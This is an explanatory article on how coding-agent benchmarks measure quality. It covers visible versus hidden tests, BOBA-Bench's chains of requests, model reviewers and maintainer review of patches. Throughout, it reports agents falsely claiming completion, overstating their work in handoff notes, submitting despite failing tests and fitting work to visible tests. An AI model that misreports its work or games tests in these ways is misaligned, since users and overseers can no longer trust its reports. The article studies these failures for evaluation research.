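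One of SpecBench's results supports this objection. SpecBench also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision in a separate project, without using SpecBench's tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. It compiled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones that it should have rejected. Sixty-one of the 299 hidden tests check for such rejections, whereas the visible tests cover individual language features. SpecBench interprets the result as overfitting to the tests that guided the compiler's development, which also concentrated on valid programs. That may explain the weakness, but a gap in a program developed without the visible tests can't be evidence that its author exploited them.

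Benchmark builders can separate some of these causes with a control. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, also measures the gap between a fixed reference design's scores on the same visible and hidden cases. When agents designed multi-storey concrete buildings, their gap exceeded that of the best-known reference designs by 0.107 units of reward (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden cases. The other half may come from overfitting or other causes.

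Drawing the visible and hidden cases from one pool is another way to keep their difficulty similar. *AgentSWE* (2026) does this in tasks where coding agents improve other AI agents. The versions the coding agents selected gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. Luck explains part of the difference, since choosing the version with the best visible score favours versions that happened to do well. But on one benchmark, two DeepSeek models had written instructions tied to keywords from the kinds of task they could see. Their versions gained 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost about 15 points each on the hidden ones. This is good evidence that the models fitted their work to the visible cases, whether or not this was deliberate.

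SpecBench deliberately uses hidden tests of a different kind from its visible ones, so the gap between the two scores can't isolate overfitting in the same way. The gap is better evidence of how much the visible score overstates a program's quality than of why it does.

### Keeping both the feedback and the measurement

Whether a benchmark should show the agent its tests depends on what the builder wants to know. Many programmers give an agent a working set of tests, and a benchmark for that situation should do the same. To find out how much the tests contribute, the builder can run the agent again without them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of control for any tool, with the model, instructions, stopping conditions and tasks unchanged. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, seeing even the tests from earlier, already completed requests raised two models'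 pass rates by 4 to 5 points.

In either case, the builder should keep a second set of tests that the agent never sees. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, scores patches during the run but reserves some workloads for a final set of tests. More rounds of feedback are no substitute for hidden tests, because the model has no reason to revise a program that already passes all the visible ones. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all the visible tests failed hidden ones, depending on the method. In one group of 55 programs, all passed the visible tests on the first attempt, but five were wrong.

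Extra hidden tests are useful even for a benchmark that already has official tests. *InfraDev* (2026), which covers the software used to train and run AI models, added hidden tests to each project's tests. Of 102 submissions that passed the official tests, 33 failed the added ones.

The second set stops being an independent check if the agent keeps receiving its results. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a method for building AI agents in which 30% to 60% of the tests are hidden. When a hidden test fails in production use, the method makes it visible and rebuilds the agent. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but somebody then has to write a new hidden test to replace the one that was revealed. Keeping the sets apart is easier in a one-off experiment. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the agents worked with 151 recordings of Quran recitation, and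 only the experimenters scored the final programs on another 107. The experimenters also removed the correct answers from the error reports that the agents received.

The hidden set should include tests that combine features, since a program can pass every single-feature test and still fail in ordinary use. Builders can also put combinations in the visible set, which helped with SpecBench's database, as long as the hidden ones are different. Running both sets on a reference solution or an independently written program would show how much of the gap between visible and hidden scores comes from the tests themselves.

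Testing behaviour also can't replace inspecting what the agent delivered. For a library, a builder can write a small program that imports it, to see whether the library works outside the agent's demo. The builder can also disable a part and rerun the tests, as Ma and colleagues did. This takes little effort and shows whether the tests depend on the code they are supposed to check. The builder has to know which part of the product matters, but the request usually makes that clear.

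Finally, a report should give the visible and hidden scores separately. *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks in scientific software, publishes both, and counts a task as solved only if every applicable hidden test passes. If two agents each pass 70% of the hidden tests, but one passes 98% of the visible tests and the other 75%, averaging the two scores would rank the first agent higher even though both did equally well on the hidden tests. The first agent's users would also be more likely to trust code that fails, because it had passed nearly all the tests they could see.

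## Long sequences of requests without outside checks

Suppose an agent repairs only one of Django's two username validators and reports the bug fixed. On SWE-bench, the agent fails that task, and the next task starts from code that people wrote. In a real project, the incomplete fix stays in place, and the next request might be to build a sign-up page that relies on it. A single-task benchmark can't show whether the agent would notice the mistake before building on it, or how much the mistake would harm later work. To measure this, a benchmark has to leave the agent's errors in place and keep sending requests.

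BOBA-Bench, from Amazon, tests coding agents on long sequences of requests without outside checks. Cuadron and Gupta presented it in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* in November 2026. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each, from 140 Python projects.

### How BOBA-Bench builds and runs a chain

A program goes through a project's history in date order and groups consecutive commits until the group changes both tests and other code. The group becomes a request if the developers' new tests fail before the change and pass after it. Otherwise the program adds more commits and runs the tests again. The median request combines three commits, and its reference patch changes 73 lines. Twenty consecutive requests make a chain.

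Language models, mostly versions of Claude Opus, wrote the request descriptions from the developers' tests, commit messages and linked issues, without seeing the reference patches. The prompt required them to ask for exactly what the tests check and to name every function the tests call. Two models then attempted the requests one at a time, starting from the developers' code. They solved 78% of those in the final benchmark. About 20% remained unsolved by either model after 16 attempts, and Cuadron and Gupta kept these if other models found nothing missing from the text. Within the chains, agents passed these unsolved requests 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the others. Later rewriting of some descriptions may partly explain this surprisingly small gap. No person has reviewed the descriptions yet.

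Each request in a run opens a new conversation, so the agent has no memory of earlier ones. It gets the request's description and the code as it stood after the previous request. When the agent submits, the grader runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the results or that it is working on a chain, and the next request arrives whether or not the tests pass. Submitting counts as reporting the request done, so a submission that fails the hidden tests for the current request is a silent miss.

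The setup differs from ordinary work in ways that affect the results. The projects are small, and half had 424 lines of code or fewer when their first chain began. The agent can't see the developers' tests for completed requests and is instructed not to modify tests. In a normal project, tests would be added with each change, and their failures would show the agent when it had broken an earlier feature. The verdicts also cover only what fixed tests can check.

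### How much of the drop is compounding

Ten models attempted every chain eight times in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Requests completed | Chains complete at the end | Chains with no failure on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% |
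| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 40.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 45.2% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

A chain is complete if the code passes every hidden test after request 20, even if something failed earlier. On average, 51% of attempts completed the chain, and just under 40% did so without any earlier failure.

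The first column is low because a request counts as completed only if the tests that earlier requests left failing now pass too. One unfixed mistake can therefore make many requests in a row count as failed. Only 8.6% of requests had new failures.

The paper's headline is that agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. Most of that drop is simple arithmetic. If each request succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the rest, the chance of getting all 20 right is

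0.95²⁰ = 36%

The real share of flawless chains is slightly higher than this, partly because failures cluster. On their first attempts, all ten models failed the same 44 chains and completed the same 46. If failures were independent, there would be fewer than one chain of each kind. Cuadron and Gupta also fitted a constant failure rate to each model. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rate is about 2.8% per request, which would make 57% of chains flawless, and the actual share on its first attempts was 55.7%. Across the ten models, the prediction was never more than 2.9 points too high.

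The share of flawless chains can't reveal harm from building on errors, because a chain stops being flawless at its first failure, when all the earlier work still passes. Earlier errors can lower the 51% only by causing new failures in a chain that is already broken, which makes a full repair less likely. Of 1,697 first attempts that broke at some point, 360 were repaired and passed every test at the end.

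So the drop from 95% to 51% helps someone decide whether to let an agent work through 20 requests unchecked, but it is poor evidence that unnoticed errors damage later work.

### Whether an unnoticed error harms later requests

In the first of two controlled comparisons, a model attempted the same request both from the developers' code and from code it had written itself, with retries until every earlier request passed. Across eleven models, success on the agents' own code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code, averaging one point lower. Agent-written code that has passed the tests is therefore nearly as good a base as human code, at least for the next few thousand lines of a small project.

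For the second comparison, Cuadron and Gupta took code containing a silent miss and issued the next request as if nothing were wrong. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests. Five models failed 13 to 24 points more often than they did after a verified success. But requests that follow a miss tend to be harder, so three of the models also attempted the very same requests from the developers' code:

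| Model | Failures after a silent miss | Failures from the developers' code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 points (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 points (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 points (12.4 to 27.2) |

This is the best evidence in the paper for its thesis, although the result for Fable 5 could be chance. The two starting points also differ in who wrote the code, but the first comparison suggests that this accounts for little of the gap. Part of the harm may come directly from the earlier mistake. For example, if a validator still accepts a trailing newline, a later test that submits a name ending in a newline to a sign-up page will fail however well the agent builds the page. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was still 14 to 26 points on requests that didn't touch the code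 involved in the missed request, though those estimates are very rough.

An earlier benchmark found a larger drop but can't say as clearly where it comes from. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, grouped commits from seven projects in five languages into 98 milestones, and had a model write each description from the reference patch. A milestone becomes available once the agent has finished the ones it depends on. Each milestone's score combines recall, the share of its fail-to-pass tests that now pass, with precision, the share of changed test results that are improvements:

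score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that passes all ten new tests but breaks ten old ones scores about 69%. Models scored over 80% when each milestone started from the developers' code, but at most 38% when they had to continue from their own code.

Partial credit makes this drop harder to explain by compounding, since one failure doesn't cancel the credit for other milestones. But inherited failures made up a growing share of the failures at later milestones, so one early mistake could lower the score several times. Some errors also stopped later tests from running. *SWE-Milestone* doesn't compare verified and unverified agent code, so it can't separate the effect of an error from the effect of building on agent-written code. It does show that agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate while damage to existing features accumulated.

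A newer benchmark, *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), has much larger steps. Its 69 tasks have 5 to 15 steps each, with two to four hours allowed for each step. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the Lua programming language and then upgrades it from version 5.1 to 5.5. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of steps but completed a whole task in only 18.5% of attempts.

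Across nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed step. Part of this gap would exist even if failures did no harm to later work, because hard tasks produce runs of failures by themselves and most steps retest the earlier work. Measuring the harm requires a control in which each step starts from a correct solution, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work.

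### How the errors get past the agent

In BOBA-Bench, 44% of first failures were regressions, where the agent broke something that had worked. Of these regressions, 85% broke behaviour from an earlier request in the same chain. In 38.5% of first failures, all the tests for the new request passed, so the work would have passed a benchmark that ran only those tests.

One regression occurred in Cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels written above a function, in this case to turn it into a command. Some of them had to work when used alone. Request 9 asked for all three to work together on one function. GPT-5.6, in a new conversation, searched the project's history for behaviour it should keep. Because the decorators were only one commit old, it concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then rewrote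 them so that two of them did nothing when used alone. The test for request 9 passed, but two tests from request 8 failed for the rest of the chain. The agent was right to look for earlier behaviour to keep, but it couldn't see request 8 or its tests. Five of the ten models still avoided the mistake on their first attempt.

In another case, the benchmark's design contributed to the error. Requests 2 and 3 for the lkml library required an output format without a colon, but the visible tests still expected one because the benchmark had hidden the developers' update to them. While working on request 4, Claude Fable 5 noticed the failing tests and put the colon back. All 87 visible tests then passed, but the work for requests 2 and 3 was broken. Request 4 hadn't asked for any change to the colon, though, and the other nine models didn't restore it.

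Some of the recorded failures may not be the agent's fault. Language models classified the 4,787 first-attempt failures by cause and attributed 795 of them (17%) to a hidden test that was stricter than the description or contradicted it. No person checked these labels. An agent couldn't have noticed such a mismatch by testing against the description.

Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. Of all submissions, 8.6% failed the hidden tests for their request. When the agent's last test run had passed, 8.3% failed. A passing run therefore raised the chance that the work was right from 91.4% to 91.7%, an even smaller increase than in the earlier example with weak tests. The agents had presumably fixed some bugs by then, but a final pass was almost no evidence that none remained.

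In at least 43 of 300 silent misses sampled from earlier runs, the agent had seen a test fail, never recorded it as passing afterwards, and submitted anyway. The same test then failed in grading.

Zeng and colleagues labelled 2,157 final reports from agents and found that in 52% of failed steps, the agent called the step complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it listed specific problems but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. When an agent claimed completion without reservations, the step failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Such claims were more informative when they came from Claude Opus 5.5, with 26% of those steps failing, compared with 43% of its steps overall.

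Successful runs on the same steps differed from failed ones mainly in what the agents checked their work against. On a task about TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, one Opus 5.5 run found and built an existing conformance test program, then fixed the bugs it exposed. A Gemini 4 Argon run that tested only against one other TLS program failed.

Coding agents also give misleading reports in everyday use. In a conversation printed in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asks an agent to recheck every part of a feature. The agent replies that all ten items are in place, and the developer responds with an error about a missing database column. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of the claims it catalogues (69.3%) as overstating what the work achieved. In one case, an agent reported "Done" after pushing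 its changes to a branch that the pull request didn't use.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents in simulated customer service falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of their failures on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Outside checks may therefore make agents' reports more honest as well as expose errors, but the telecom tasks also differed in other ways. In a separate set of tasks with personal apps, where agents recorded success or failure in a database, they falsely recorded success in 75.8% of their failures. That figure comes from old models, such as GPT-4o, so it is a poor guide to current ones.

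### Whether another model can catch the error

A team could have a second agent review each change. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta paired each of 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing who had written them. Reviewers could run the code and write tests, and could accept, reject or abstain.

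The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of them, including all the Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong implementation and accepted its correct counterpart in only 18.8% of the pairs.

Opus 5.5's checks are even less useful in practice than one might expect from these rates, because most submissions are correct. At the 8.6% failure rate above, 1,000 submissions would include 86 wrong ones. Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of the wrong implementations and rejected 7.8% of the correct ones, so it would reject about 20 of the 86 wrong submissions and about 71 of the 914 correct ones. More than three quarters of its rejections would be mistaken.

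The review task was hard. The original agents had run tests before submitting nearly all of the wrong implementations, so they had probably already fixed many obvious errors. Some implementations did what the request asked but broke an earlier feature, which is easy to overlook. Others may have failed only because a hidden test was unfair, in which case a reviewer who accepted them was arguably right. Still, a second agent in this position is a weak substitute for an outside check.

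The strict reviewers do even worse when they review their own work. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of other models'. They didn't know which model had written the code, so they probably made the same mistakes while reviewing as while writing.

### What one outside message adds

The last set of experiments gave the agent reliable outside feedback. If any of the chain's hidden tests failed after a request other than the last, the agent got one chance to repair the work before the next request. It made the repair in a new conversation, where it received the original description and a message saying only that external verification had failed.

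This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for the three GPT models it was too small to distinguish from chance. Agents repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the next request, compared with 8% to 30% when left alone. A successful repair also seemed to make later failures less likely. In related runs with five models, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one, though the errors that agents could repair may have been milder.

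The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points. An agent that starts a new conversation has to work out what the code is for before it can fix it, and may break something else in the process.

A more specific message helped more than repeating the vague one. Cuadron and Gupta went back to the failed requests and compared the bare message with one that also named the failing tests:

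| Model | Repaired after one bare message | After up to four bare messages | After one message naming the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 28.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.6% | 14.4% | 37.1% |

In the Cleo case, one of the failing tests is called `test_argument_decorator`, which would have pointed the agent to the feature it had broken. With only the bare message, the agent has to search for an error it has already failed to find. But agents that knew the test names also changed more code, and 12% of their repairs broke another test, compared with 5% to 7% after a bare message.

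These experiments use the hidden tests to decide when to send the message, so they show what a perfect checker could achieve. A person trying out the program will sometimes complain about code that works. To measure the cost, the researchers rejected some correct submissions at random, using GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on 100 chains, with one continuous conversation per chain:

| Correct submissions rejected | GPT-5.6, chains completed | GPT-6 Astra, chains completed |
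|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 64% |
| One in ten | 58% | 64% |
| One in two | 47% | 53% |
| No checker at all | 44% | 49% |

The code still passed its tests after about 98% of the false alarms. False alarms broke code more often when each repair began in a new conversation. In that setup, with a false-alarm rate of one in ten, the agent broke a passing test in 3.5% to 11.4% of the unnecessary repairs.

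The table also suggests that agents benefited from knowing which work was wrong, not merely from a second look at it. When the checker raised one false alarm for every two correct submissions, agents got far more second looks than with a perfect checker but completed fewer chains. The strict model reviewers rejected about half of the correct implementations, so even if they caught every error, false alarms would probably cancel most of the benefit. Opus 5.5 rejected few enough correct implementations to do little harm, but it would miss more than three quarters of the errors, leaving them for the next request to build on.

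## Comparing test results with human review of the same code

Even fair and thorough hidden tests cover only part of what a developer looks for before accepting a patch. For example, an agent could fix Django's newline bug by leaving the pattern alone and pasting the same five-line check for a final newline into both validators. The username tests would pass, but a maintainer would probably ask for the simpler change to the pattern. If the agent also adds no test of its own, a later developer could reintroduce the bug without noticing, because the grader's tests are not included in the patch.

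Whether a project accepts a patch can also depend on documentation, naming habits and requirements so familiar that nobody writes them down. Benchmarks can grade some of this separately. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* describes tasks in which agents add missing tests to a repository. Top scores are only in the mid 40s, and the biggest problem is that agents write tests that also pass on broken code.

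### METR's first comparison

In August 2025, METR compared test results with its own staff's review of the same patches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. It passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none, including the four that had passed every test, could be merged without substantial extra work.

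| Problem found in review | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from problems with the core function, problems were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed. METR estimated that a passing patch needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original task took.

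One task was to write a function that extracts part of a string and counts an emoji made of several code points as one character. The agent's version starts by checking the types of its three arguments, and the developers' version doesn't. No test passes an argument of the wrong type, so the test results can't show whether those checks are useful or clutter, but a reviewer who knows the project's conventions could judge that.

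The study is better evidence of what tests miss than of how often passing code is unusable, because it includes only four passing patches. If half of all such patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and the model is old.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used actual maintainers and a larger sample. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from people.

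Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR counted patches that failed as rejected, after a check of 31 of them, across 27 tasks, found only one task where valid work had failed the tests.

The five models passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts. Maintainers would merge about 21%, which is 34.9 points lower, so they accepted fewer than four in ten of the patches that had passed.

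However, they accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which their projects had already merged. METR treats this as noise in the reviews and corrects for it:

adjusted merge rate = share of AI patches accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. This adjustment reduces the average gap between test pass rates and maintainer acceptance rates to 24.2 percentage points. METR also uses it for its headline claim that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

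The 68% human rate comes from only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's intervals don't include. The gap would be about 18 points if the rate were at one end of that range and about 30 if it were at the other, so the gap is well established but its size is less certain.

Many rejections were for poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's standards. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models. Maintainers also rejected patches that passed the tests but failed to solve the problem or broke other code.

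The comparison with people is uneven. The human patches had typically gone through comments and revision before the projects merged them, while each agent had one attempt and no feedback. Maintainers may also have recognised some old patches. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and a round of comments might have fixed many of the agents' patches.

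METR also found that the maintainers' merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that led the field at release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study doesn't show how many patches from current models maintainers would accept.

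### Most tests passed, few assignments finished

METR's maintainers judged patches for issues that were already written down. In many companies, only colleagues know part of what is being requested. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) presents 101 assignments in 101 real repositories, each set in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent gets a short handoff and has to collect the remaining requirements from colleagues and company records before private tests grade its code.

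*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the handoff averages just over 200 words and that the missing requirements are spread over six colleagues on average. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files on average, and agents have eight hours. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
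|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

As with BOBA-Bench's chains, an all-or-nothing rule can produce a gap like this by itself. If an assignment had six independent parts and an agent got each one right 63% of the time, it would complete

0.63⁶ = 6%

of its assignments.

To measure the effect of missing information, the researchers gave two models the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra then passed nearly 79% of the tests, so missing information accounts for about 16 of the 37 percentage points it had lost. It still lost the other 21 points with the complete requirements.

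GPT-6 Astra still completed exactly eight assignments. If each assignment had six independent parts, the rise to 79% should have increased that number to about 24. It didn't, probably because real assignments have many more parts and the unfinished ones usually had several separate faults, so fixing only some of them didn't complete the assignment. Full information wasn't enough to finish more assignments, but it may still have mattered.

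Claude Opus 5.5's runs had both kinds of problem. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up in 153 of 450 cases. It also failed to implement requirements it knew about, and these caused 56% of the test failures that the researchers could trace to a requirement. (GPT-6 Astra classified the agents' behaviour, and another model played the colleagues, so real colleagues might have been more or less helpful.)

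Opus 5.5's handoff notes would have misled a reviewer, because 255 of the 826 requirements it reported as done failed their tests. A list of the requirements with their test results would be more useful to a manager than the 63% or 8% figure.

Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports a similar gap on Stripe's benchmark of payment integrations, where the average score was 78.1% but only 29.4% of runs passed every check. Strict scoring doesn't always produce low completion rates. Wong (2026), in *ORGWorld*, counts a simulated office workday as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited, and Claude Fable 5.2 solves 69.6% of the workdays. These involve much more than programming, so the two completion rates aren't comparable.

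### Grading with a rubric

A rubric lists the qualities to grade and describes what earns each score. It lets a grader assess things that are hard to test, and several people can apply the same one.

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, built 129 tasks from recordings of people using coding agents. The tasks have no reference patch. Instead, a judge model scores each result from 0 to 2 on eleven qualities in three groups. The overall score is roughly

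0.5 × accuracy + 0.35 × code quality + 0.15 × user experience

Experts chose the weights. The judge can assess seven of the qualities by reading the code, but the other four, including whether the program runs and how its interface behaves, need evidence from running it. The judge scores every result three times, and a fixed rule combines the scores.

In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to build a workflow manager. It wrote the server code but left only a placeholder in place of the user-facing pages. Tests of the server could have passed, but the interface scored zero on the rubric. After receiving that feedback, the model added working pages, forms and navigation.

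A rubric is useful only if different graders apply it in much the same way. Shi and colleagues had two people score each result independently and give their reasons. A third person read both assessments, inspected the result and set a reference score. The team revised the rubric's descriptions until people agreed well. They then compared the judge model's scores with the reference scores and rewrote the model's instructions where the scores differed.

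On whether a quality deserved a zero or something better, the judge's agreement was 93.0%, against 92.9% for people. That sounds excellent, but two graders who rarely give zeros will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each gave a zero 5% of the time, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so 93% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. On the exact scores of 0, 1 and 2, the judge matched or beat people only on some qualities, such as architecture. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's agreement with people needs to improve.

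Models in Trace2Eval gained 10.05 points on average when they revised their work with the rubric's feedback, but the same rubric and judge graded both versions, so the higher score isn't independent proof of quality. Models gained less from a second attempt without feedback, which suggests that the feedback helped, at least by the rubric's standard.

Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench, which has a validation agent write some of the tests, combines tests and quality scores differently. A "tasteful solve" must meet all of these conditions:

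- the fixed tests and the validation agent's tests pass
- the rubric score is above 0.5
- the bloat score is below 2×
- the scores for following the codebase's practices and for relative taste are each above 2 out of 5

In Trace2Eval's weighted average, good code can compensate for a poor interface. A result with full marks for accuracy and code quality but zero for user experience would score about 85%. Senior SWE-Bench's thresholds don't allow this trade-off, which is closer to how a maintainer decides whether to merge. But thresholds make small scoring errors matter more. A solution with a bloat score of 1.9× can pass while one at 2.1× fails, although few readers would notice the difference.

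Programs can measure some aspects of quality without a judge. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tracks verbosity and structural erosion as agents repeatedly extend their code. Such measures are repeatable and take few resources to run, but they don't show whether a long explanation helps the next developer.

### Choosing between a test score and a review

METR needed 343 reviews to assess five models, and a sixth model would require more, whereas rerunning the tests would take only machine time. Reviewers are also inconsistent, as the 68% acceptance rate for human patches shows, and they can overlook a bug that one well-chosen test would expose.

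But disagreement among reviewers and the narrowness of tests are different kinds of error. Random disagreement averages out over enough patches. Running the same tests on ten times as many patches gives a more precise score, but the tests still say nothing about documentation. A team can use both methods economically by running the tests first and reviewing only some of the patches that pass:

1. Decide what the result is for. Sound tests are enough to compare how often two models produce the required behaviour, to check whether an upgrade has made an agent worse, or to discard patches that break existing features. The difference between the scores should exceed the margin of error.
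2. Review passing patches before using a score to estimate how much code a project will accept, how much developer time an agent saves, or whether it can merge changes without supervision. If half are acceptable, a random sample of 50 gives a margin of about 14 points.
3. Mix in human patches, hide who wrote what, and have two people review some of the same patches. This shows how much of the rejection rate comes from the reviewers.
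4. Record the reason for each rejection and the time needed to fix the patch. A missed bug can become a new test and a formatting problem can become an automatic check, which leaves reviewers more time for design and unstated requirements.
5. Use a model with a rubric to cover more patches only after comparing it with people on examples that played no part in tuning it. Repeat the comparison when the judge or the kind of work changes.

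Even when a sample of patches is good enough to justify a general policy, the next patch may still be bad. For code that handles payments or personal data, where one bad change could do serious harm, a person should still review each patch before the project merges it.
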